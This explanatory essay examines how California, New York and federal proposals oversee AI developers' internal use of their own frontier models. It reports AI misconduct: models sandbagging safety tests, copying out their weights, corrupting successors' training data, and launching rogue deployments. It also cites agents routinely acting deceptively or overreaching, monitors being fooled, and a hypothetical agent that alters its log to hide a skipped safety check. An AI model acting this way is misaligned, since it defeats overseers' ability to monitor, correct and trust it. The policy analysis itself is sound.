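# Why oversight of internal AI use settled on transparency rather than approval

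## What internal AI use is and how governments can oversee it

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. They sell access to many of these models and also use them in-house to write software, run experiments and look for faults in other models. Internal use, which some writers call internal deployment, is a developer's use of its own model for real work inside the company, whether or not it ever releases the model to the public.

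California, New York and the European Union all have rules that bear on internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules as requiring a plan for managing the risks and reports on the risks that remain. The European rules are less clear on this point than the American ones. None of the rules requires a developer to get a government's permission before its staff start using a model.

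Staff at AI companies usually have a model well before anyone else does. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April, gave access to a few cybersecurity partners, and said it did not plan to release the model generally.

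### Where internal use begins

Internal use of an AI model starts when the developer's employees, or other AI systems, rely on the model's output. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) counts a system as in internal use once it performs tasks and generates value, but only within the organisation that created it. Internal use is distinct from training, testing and release. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Testing measures what the trained model can do. Release makes the model available to people outside the developer, even if only to a few chosen customers.

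A developer uses AI internally when, for example, an engineer gives a finished model access to the company's code and asks it to improve the training of its successor. The model proposes a change to the training method, writes the code, runs a small trial on the company's computers and reads the results. If they look good, it adds the change to the code that will train the successor. The successor is still in training, the finished model may or may not have been through all its tests, and nobody outside the company has access to either.

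*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) described much the same sequence as a plausible account of future systems. Parts of it are now ordinary practice. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex, its coding model, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

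The boundary between research and company operations is blurry in practice. A model that speeds up the development of its successor is used for both, and a company may go from experimenting with it to relying on it daily without ever making a specific decision to deploy it.

Writers also disagree about which models count. Stix and colleagues count a system only if it is available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock and colleagues reject that test because a released model that writes training code raises the same questions about autonomy and control as an unreleased one. They count any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models. Delaney and colleagues include unreleased models, plus released ones that run inside the company with greater capabilities, more access or fewer safety filters. A public chatbot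 that helps the legal team draft letters, with its usual filters on, is internal use in the ordinary sense, but it raises little concern and falls outside all three definitions.

### How internal use differs from release

Before releasing a model to the public, developers train it to refuse harmful requests and add content filters. Inside the company, researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. Stix and colleagues suggested that internal safeguards may also be weaker for a commercial reason, since making an internal model safe does less to protect a company's reputation or please its customers than making a public product safe. They acknowledged that this was speculative because outsiders could see so little. At least one developer, Anthropic, has since described a check before internal use. It set aside 24 hours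 to stress-test the alignment of Mythos Preview, meaning how well its behaviour matched the company's intentions, before opening it widely to staff.

A model used internally may also have more access than one that customers reach through a fixed interface with limited permissions. It may be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Employees may also be able to rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. Stix and colleagues point out that an employee who can do this could tell the model to always act in the employee's interest.

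Companies can change an internal model more freely than a public product, which needs stable versions because customers build on it. Engineers can retrain the internal model on company code, connect it to new tools, or copy it and adapt each copy to a different job. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then modifies daily through February. By March its capabilities may have changed substantially, even though no single modification looked important.

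An internal model also has no outside users to notice its faults. When a public model misbehaves, customers complain, researchers investigate and journalists write about it, whatever the developer chooses to disclose. Employees will notice some faults in an internal model, but the company decides whether anyone else hears about them.

### The dangers

A model may act against its developer's intentions. Delaney and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary failure, where the model is unable to do a task. Their examples include a model underperforming on a safety test to hide an ability, copying its own weights out of the company, or corrupting the data that will train its successor. The effects of corrupted training could compound across generations of models and be hard to detect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides the most direct outside evidence. METR,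 a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to. METR knew of no agent taking egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. These findings apply to the models of early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

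Employees and contractors can steal or misuse a model. A malicious insider could use a capable model to help carry out a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon, and a helpful-only version would not refuse. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney call internal systems a prime target for sophisticated attackers, including nation-states. Once someone has copied the weights outside the company, the developer's monitoring no longer covers that copy, and whoever holds it can train the safety measures away. Delaney and colleagues concentrate on insiders because an internal model is probably no easier for an outside hacker to steal than a released one. They also regard reporting about insiders as a gap in current industry practice, which leaves people outside the companies little basis for judging how well companies guard against insider threats.

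AI may speed up AI research where the public cannot see it. Stix and colleagues describe a loop in which a model helps to build a better model, which then does more of the research. Over the past decade, outsiders could follow AI progress by extrapolating from public models. If the fastest progress happens inside companies, that method stops working, and governments have less time to prepare. Kwon and Casper recorded OpenAI's goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, reported that the company said that September it had built the intern. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code is a loose measure of research progress, since a team can write far more of it without learning more,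 and Anthropic writes that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor autonomously and that it will not inevitably do so. Even so, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, over 1,300 frontier-company employees called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

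### The tools of oversight

The table below lists the tools a government can use to oversee internal use, from weakest to strongest. "The authority" means whichever public body the law puts in charge.

| Tool | Who must act first | What the authority learns | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | The developer, by publishing its method | How the developer intends to assess and limit catastrophic risk | Use continues |
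| Confidential summary | The developer, on a schedule | The developer's own conclusions about risk from internal use | Use continues |
| Notification | The developer, at an event that the law specifies | That a company, a model or a use exists | Use continues |
| Incident report | The developer, after something goes wrong | What happened | Use continues unless the developer halts it |
| External audit | The developer, by letting the auditor in | An independent view of whether controls exist and work, if the findings reach it | Use continues |
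| Emergency order | The authority | Nothing new; it acts on what it already knows | Use continues |
| Approval | The developer, by applying | Whatever the application must contain | Use may not begin |

A published framework describes in general terms how a company assesses the risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and may contain little about any particular model. It becomes useful later, when someone can compare what the company did with what it wrote. A confidential summary can disclose more because competitors will not read it. The authority still receives conclusions without the underlying test data, and Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly confirm such reports without access to the models. Kwon and Casper list this shortage of information as one of three gaps in the 2025 rules.

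Notification may consist of a single form. New York's law, for instance, requires large developers to register, which gives the authority a list of companies but not of the models they run internally. Even this limited list helps, because a power to demand documents is of little use to an authority that does not know whom to ask. Incident reports contain more information but arrive only after a failure, and the authority may have seen nothing of the months of normal operation that led up to it.

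In an external audit, someone other than the developer does the checking. METR's recent assessment resembled one, though participation was voluntary. As part of related work, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and disabled or fooled some of them with modest effort. A company would be unlikely to discover such weaknesses from its own paperwork. But in its assessment, METR let participants redact their non-public information and withdraw silently at any point before they approved its use. A law could set stricter terms, but the auditor would still only make findings, and someone else would have to act on them.

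An emergency order lets the authority limit or stop ongoing use of a model because of an imminent danger. The authority has to act first, so it must already know about the model and have grounds for calling the danger imminent. Approval instead requires the developer to apply, and to supply whatever evidence the law demands, before its staff may start using the model.

### When the authority stays silent

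If an authority doesn't respond, an approval law blocks even harmless internal use, while a disclosure law lets even dangerous use continue. Mythos Preview illustrates the difference. Suppose a law had required approval for internal use, Anthropic had applied in time to start on 24 February 2026, and the authority had still not answered by 7 April. Anthropic's staff would have spent those six weeks waiting to use the model. Under a disclosure law with quarterly summaries, they could have used it throughout, and the authority might first have read about it after the public announcement.

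Similarly, a company that fails to file a required summary breaks the law but can keep running its model, while a company that fails to apply for approval can't legally start. Staff could still go ahead without approval, though, and an authority that can't see inside the company may never find out, so approval depends on information too.

Legislators can also combine the two. A law might require developers to give notice 30 days before use begins and let them proceed unless the authority objects. The developer has to wait, as it would under approval, but it can go ahead even if the authority never reviews the notice.

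If the authority has no power to stop internal use, or does not use it, the developer decides whether to proceed. Developers do sometimes hold back. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026 after tests indicated that they could have advanced hacking abilities. The share of the company's processors working on Astra-class models fell by about 59 percent the following week. Allocation to its other models rose by about 17 percent, which offset most of the decline.

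## Early proposals for licences and conditions on use

On 16 May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules, Altman first suggested a federal body that would license AI work beyond a set level of capability and could revoke a licence (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself outside the company.

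Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) proposed "licensing or registration requirements for development and release" of models above a threshold of capabilities. The wording does not single out internal use, which comes between development and release. A development licence would have covered it in practice, because a company that could not legally train a model would have had no model to use. But once a company had a licence, its staff could have used the model however they liked unless the licence restricted use. Registration would have limited internal use much less, since it only identifies developers to the government.

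Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, preferred the example of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under his proposal, developers would have to convince outside scientists that a product's benefits outweighed its harms before releasing it widely, and an agency could recall it afterwards.

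These comparisons have quite different implications for internal use. A nuclear plant is dangerous on its owner's site while the owner is running it, so a licence on that model would cover a company's own use of its AI. Marcus's review would begin when a product was about to reach the public, and a model that stayed inside the company would never need one. (The real FDA gets involved earlier. As Kwon and Casper point out, drug companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins.)

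A federal AI agency had support from senators in both parties, including Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker, according to the law firm Pillsbury. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, disagreed. She wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular high-risk uses, and said only that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme for such a broad technology. Altman replied that he thought licensing would make sense as companies approached artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, and that he did not mean it for the models of 2023.

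Altman also told the senators that building a very powerful system in secret and then "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well. He was arguing for releasing models early and gradually, but his point applies equally to a company that uses its best model internally for months before anyone else knows about it.

### President Biden's reporting order

The Biden administration required reports instead of licences. Its executive order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order told the Commerce Secretary to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could seriously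 threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception.

The companies had to report on their current and planned training, on who held the model weights and how they protected them, and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too. Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the reporting duty for models applied to any that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

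Because the duty began when a company planned to train a model, the company could not have avoided it by keeping the model in-house. The government would have known that the model existed and how it performed on some tests for dangerous capabilities, but less about what staff did with it afterwards. Using one model to help train another might have counted as an activity "related to" development, but the order did not list internal use separately. Companies also did not have to wait for a reply before training, using or releasing a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but both of the bills below use its figure of 10^26.

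### What SB 1047 required before training

California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, went further than the federal order by requiring developers to take precautions and banning some uses outright. The version both houses passed in August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, along with some expensive modifications of them. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

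Several duties applied before training started. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers such as foreign states. It had to write a safety and security protocol, put a senior employee in charge of following it, publish a redacted copy and show the full text to the state Attorney General on request. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm. It also had to address the possibility that someone could use the model to create another dangerous model, a risk close to the self-improvement loop that worries Stix and colleagues.

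The bill also required the developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative under the developer's control, including copies that only its own staff used. A shutdown would not have stopped a stolen copy. The developer had to describe in its own protocol when it would carry out a shutdown, taking into account any disruption to critical infrastructure. No state official could order a shutdown directly, though the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction.

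### Whether the ban reached internal use

The bill's central prohibition covered internal use. It would have barred a developer from using a covered model, or making it available to others, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm. The prohibition would also have applied to a copy that staff ran without its safety filters.

The ban exempted use that was "exclusively related to" training the model, reasonably evaluating it, or complying with state or federal law. So testing whether a model could design a pathogen would have been exempt, but using the same model to write code for a commercial product would not. A separate clause exempted developers where the rules strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

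It is less clear how the ban would have applied to AI research. If an engineer had used a finished model to improve the training of its successor, the ban would probably have applied, because the exemption covered the training "of the covered model". That phrase most naturally means the model the engineer is using, and the successor is a different model. A developer might have argued otherwise if the successor was a further-trained version of the first model. OpenAI's use of Codex to debug the training of new Codex releases would have been a difficult case, but the bill never became law, so no court had to decide it.

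Before the first use outside the exemption, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to it. The developer did all of this itself, and nobody in government had to accept the results before use began. The bill therefore set conditions on internal use without requiring a licence.

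The state would have learned of a model's use after it began. Within 30 days of the first use outside the exemption, a senior officer would have had to send the Attorney General a signed statement describing the harms that the model might cause and how the officer had checked that the company was complying. If the bill had been in force in 2026, and Anthropic's staff had started using Claude Mythos Preview for ordinary work on 24 February, the company's statement would have been due by 26 March, 12 days before the public heard of the model.

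Developers had to submit later statements every year, but only while the model remained in "commercial or public use" or available for it. It is unclear whether a company's private use of its own model would count as commercial. If not, the Attorney General might have received only one statement about an internal model. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year, which would have helped to fill the gap.

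Enforcement went through the courts. For a violation that caused injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that only just met the $100 million threshold, those limits came to about $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages or an injunction, and an injunction could have stopped internal use. But the state would have needed to know about the dangerous use and then persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable. The bill did not define "unreasonable", though it listed some factors for the court to weigh, such as how the developer's protocol compared with those of its competitors.

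In the spring of 2024, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described a state entity that would oversee the development of powerful models. The bill's final text included a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, and one member each from the AI industry and the open-source community. The board would approve a state agency's regulations and guidance on computing thresholds, audits and the prevention of unreasonable risks, but it had no role in deciding whether a particular company could train, use or release a particular model.

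### Governor Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". This objection concerns which models to regulate, and it applies equally to internal use and release. It only partly fits the bill, because size decided which developers had to assess their models, but the ban depended on whether a model posed an unreasonable risk.

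Newsom's second reason is more relevant to internal use. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". The objection has some merit, since a company whose staff summarised meetings with a covered model would have had to do the same assessment as one that let the model rewrite its training code. But a rule based on context would still have covered some internal use. An agent that can start training runs and read a company's most valuable code is in a high-risk setting by most standards, even if no customer ever uses it. Newsom did not apply his argument to either kind of internal use.

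He also wanted regulation to be based on evidence and to keep pace with the technology. That is reasonable, but it is difficult for internal use because of a problem that Kwon and Casper call circular. Regulators need information to oversee these systems, and only oversight can compel companies to provide it.

Newsom's veto message never mentions internal use. He did not object to the ban on using dangerous models or to the shutdown requirement. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought that a California-only law might well be justified. It would be a mistake to read the veto as a considered rejection of limits on internal use, but it did remove the only bill of that period that would have imposed them in the state where many of the leading developers are based. The following year Wiener introduced SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee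 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described as "much narrower than its predecessor" and focused on transparency.

### Altman's reversal

By then Altman, the best-known advocate of licensing, had changed his mind. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, he said it would be "disastrous" to make developers vet their systems before release, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* describes the idea he rejected as government approval before release, which is a stronger requirement. Rejecting either was a reversal, because in 2023 he had asked for both mandatory tests and a licence. Fortune (2025) called the new testimony "worlds away" from the old.

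The hearing was about competition with China, and Altman told the committee that American models were the best in the world but not ahead by "a huge amount of time". He still wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In 2023 he had wanted licences only for future, more powerful systems. Models had become considerably more capable in the two years since, so by his earlier reasoning the case for a licence should have been getting stronger.

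Altman has since warmed to voluntary government involvement. In September 2026, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* reported that he called the Trump administration's voluntary review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process".

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal bill that came much closer to requiring approval. It was the day Newsom signed SB 53, and exactly a year after the SB 1047 veto. The two senators had led the 2023 hearing at which Altman called for licences. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

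Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to join the bill's programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. The department would attack the models at least as hard as it expected real adversaries to, and look for signs of scheming, loss of control and usefulness to foreign militaries. Developers could not deploy a model without complying, but the model would not have to achieve a particular result. Breaking either the participation rule or the deployment ban would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department would also study options for a permanent system, including full licensing, and nationalisation if superintelligence seemed likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

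The bill defines "deploy" as giving someone access to the model outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore train a model, give it to thousands of its own engineers and have it work on the next generation without deploying it under the bill. Leaving out this internal use is odd given the senators' concerns, since the department's plan for permanent oversight would have to consider models' ability to automate AI development, which companies mostly do with models in-house. SB 1047 did not make release depend on government testing, but its ban on unreasonable risk covered internal use as well as release.

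Kwon and Casper conclude that systems used only inside a company would face no enforcement, however dangerous they were, but that seems slightly too strong. According to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, the rules would apply to anyone who starts a training run for an advanced model, and the daily fine also covers refusal to take part. On that reading, the department could demand an unreleased model's weights and fine a developer that withheld them, but only if it knew the model existed. Even if tests of the model went badly, the ban on deployment would not stop the developer's own staff from using it.

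The bill gained a third sponsor, Senator Marsha Blackburn, in March 2026, but PolicyRisk lists no roll-call votes on it.

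## The reporting laws of California and New York

The United States has no federal law on internal AI use, so the binding rules have come from the states. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish how they manage the risks of internal use, send the state regular summaries and report certain incidents, but it does not require them to wait for a reply.

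SB 53 grew out of Newsom's veto of SB 1047. After the veto, he convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener's press release that July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the rewritten SB 53 as a way to put the group's "trust, but verify" approach into law. Companies would choose how to manage their risks and disclose what they were doing, and the state would have some means of checking.

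### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Neither test depends on whether a model is released, so a company can't avoid the act by keeping its best model for internal use.

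Nearly every duty refers to "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
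- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition covers internal use because it includes the word "use." An agent that broke out of a company's systems and shut down a power grid would easily meet it, but some of the dangers specific to internal use are harder to fit within it. A model that subtly corrupts its successor's training data may do its damage over several generations of models, without any single incident. A company whose models are rapidly improving one another in private has not created a catastrophic risk under the act by that fact alone, although Stix and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons to worry about internal use.

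### The framework and the review before extensive use

A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics, three of which directly concern internal use. The developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also describe how it protects the weights of unreleased models against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders, and how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally".

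This review is the closest SB 53 comes to a checkpoint before internal use. The company carries it out and decides what happens next. The act does not define "extensively", so each company has to decide what it means. Presumably a trial by ten researchers wouldn't count, but giving a model to most of the engineering staff would. A company could pick a clear trigger, such as a number of users or access to training code. If it leaves the term vague, a model that spreads gradually from team to team might never prompt a review.

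The act also sets no standard that the model has to meet. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out, developers need only explain whether and how they handle catastrophic risk. The framework has some force because developers must comply with it. If a company writes that no model will get access to training code before passing a particular test, giving a model that access without the test is a violation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) credits mandated transparency with holding developers to their safety commitments in this way.

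But the company decides how strict its commitments are, and it can revise them. It must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Under that wording, a company could loosen a limit, start using the model the same day and tell the public almost a month later.

Developers may also redact the published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 does not entitle any official to see it on request. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General that right.

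The act's other public document, the transparency report, does not cover models that stay inside the company. A developer must publish one before or when it "deploys" a new model, which means making the model available to a third party for a purpose other than developing or evaluating it. When Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, the act therefore did not require the company to publish anything about that particular model. The company would have had to publish a report when the cybersecurity partners got access, unless they were only helping to evaluate the model.

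### The summary sent to the Office of Emergency Services

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally. This summary is the state's main source of information about a model in internal use. The office ordinarily coordinates the state's response to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires.

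The developer can replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing, and the office doesn't have to agree. The choice of schedule can matter a good deal when models improve quickly. A company that assessed a new model in February and reported at the end of each calendar quarter would send its summary by 31 March. If it reported twice a year, the office might not receive the summary until the end of June, by which time the model could have a successor.

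The word "any" creates another gap, because a company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. The company could not easily stop assessing altogether, since it must follow its framework, which has to describe how it assesses internal use. But the framework also determines how often it assesses, how thoroughly, and at what point in a model's life. The act does not define "internal use" either, so it is unclear whether the summary should cover a model that staff are testing but not yet using for work.

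Suppose a company reports in a summary that its newest agent can disable the system that monitors it, and that staff will keep using the agent while engineers work on a fix. The act does not clearly require anyone at the office to read the summary, let alone respond to it. It directs the office to review incident reports, but for summaries it requires only a confidential channel and access strictly limited to staff with a specific need to know. The office may forward incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the act does not say whether it may forward summaries. Although the act does not expressly forbid this, a cautious official might conclude that it isn't allowed.

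SB 53 doesn't let the office demand the test results behind a summary, inspect the model, or order the company to limit or stop its use. The office could ask, but the company could refuse. The Attorney General could sue if the summary were materially false or if the company had broken its own framework. In this example, the company has reported the danger honestly, so it can keep using the model unless it promised in its framework to stop in such a case. SB 53 leaves other state laws in place, so a government lawyer might find a general power to intervene in one of them.

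Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, but the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services. If the office takes the narrow view of its power to forward them, the Attorney General may never see a misleading summary.

Two months after SB 53 was signed, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no emergency power. The group argued that transparency and verification may be too slow to protect the public from unexpected dangers.

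### Critical safety incidents

Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police. The report has to state whether the incident involved internal use. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

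1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

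The deception category matters most for internal use because it is the only one that can apply before harm occurs. If someone stole the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. This is strange, since the developer can't monitor a stolen copy.

Even in the deception category, a company must report an incident only if it demonstrates a materially higher risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. For example, an internal agent might edit its own activity log to hide that it skipped a safety check, deceiving its developer and evading monitoring in the course of ordinary work. The company would be the first to judge whether this met the condition. The office would receive a constant stream of reports if companies had to report every deceptive action of the kind that METR found to be routine. But if a company treats each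 one as too minor, the office may receive none, and would have little basis for disagreeing.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

The state may have its best chance of learning about a company's judgement from an employee who disagrees with it. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who warns the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows in court that the warning contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the warning.

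Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation, and officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except when a report accuses one of them.

Under SB 53, a covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Many of the people who use internal models most heavily, such as engineers working on the next training run, are not covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a violation of the law, but running a dangerous model internally doesn't in itself violate SB 53. An engineer who reported a serious danger that broke no law could therefore be unprotected, while a colleague on the safety team who reported the same danger would be protected. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower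 Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traced the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to file a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement or breaks its own framework. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, even though they too must report incidents. Summaries, incident reports and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist can't obtain them by request.

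### What the September 2025 amendments removed

SB 53 was stricter until its last weeks as a bill. The Assembly committee, which had earlier passed it 10–0, listed many changes that lawmakers made in response to opponents before a hearing on 11 September 2025. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

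The most important amendment for internal use removed a proposed requirement that developers publish their risk assessments of internally used models. Developers instead give the state the confidential summaries, so outside researchers cannot compare what a company told the state with what its model later did.

The amendments also dropped the independent audits due to begin in 2030, which left the act with no outside check even in the long run. A framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but a company that barely uses them can presumably say so.

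The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, that is a drop from 2 percent of annual revenue to 0.2 percent, and the share is smaller for larger companies. The amendments also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

Lawmakers also limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm. They took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, excused false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and excluded risks from lawful federal government activity. They removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the act covers. Instead, California's Department of Technology makes annual recommendations, which the Legislature can adopt only by passing a new law.

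### New York's first version and its ban on unreasonable risk

New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have limited internal use directly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The act defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

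The ban covered internal use because the act defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it available to others. A company therefore deployed a model as soon as its own staff started using it. That internal use would not count as deployment under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's narrower definition.

The New York definition had exceptions for training or developing the model, for evaluating it or other frontier models, and for complying with the law. A company could have used a finished model to grade its successor's test answers, because that is evaluating another frontier model. As under SB 1047, the ban would probably have applied to using the finished model to write its successor's training code, because the development exception covered only "the frontier model" itself.

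Before the first use outside these exceptions, the developer had to put a safety and security protocol in place, publish a redacted copy and implement safeguards against unreasonable risk. The Attorney General could request a copy in which the developer redacted only what federal law required. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, but it did not need government approval for any of these steps.

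The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could also ask a court for an injunction. A judge could therefore have ordered a company to stop using its own model. But the first version required neither a regular summary of internal use nor the signed statement to the Attorney General that SB 1047 had included. Unless an incident occurred or an employee talked, the Attorney General might not have known about a violation.

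New York's definition of an incident was much broader than California's. Developers had 72 hours to report events such as a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, the escape or theft of model weights, or a model acting without a user's request. An event counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, but nobody had to have been hurt.

### How New York adopted California's approach

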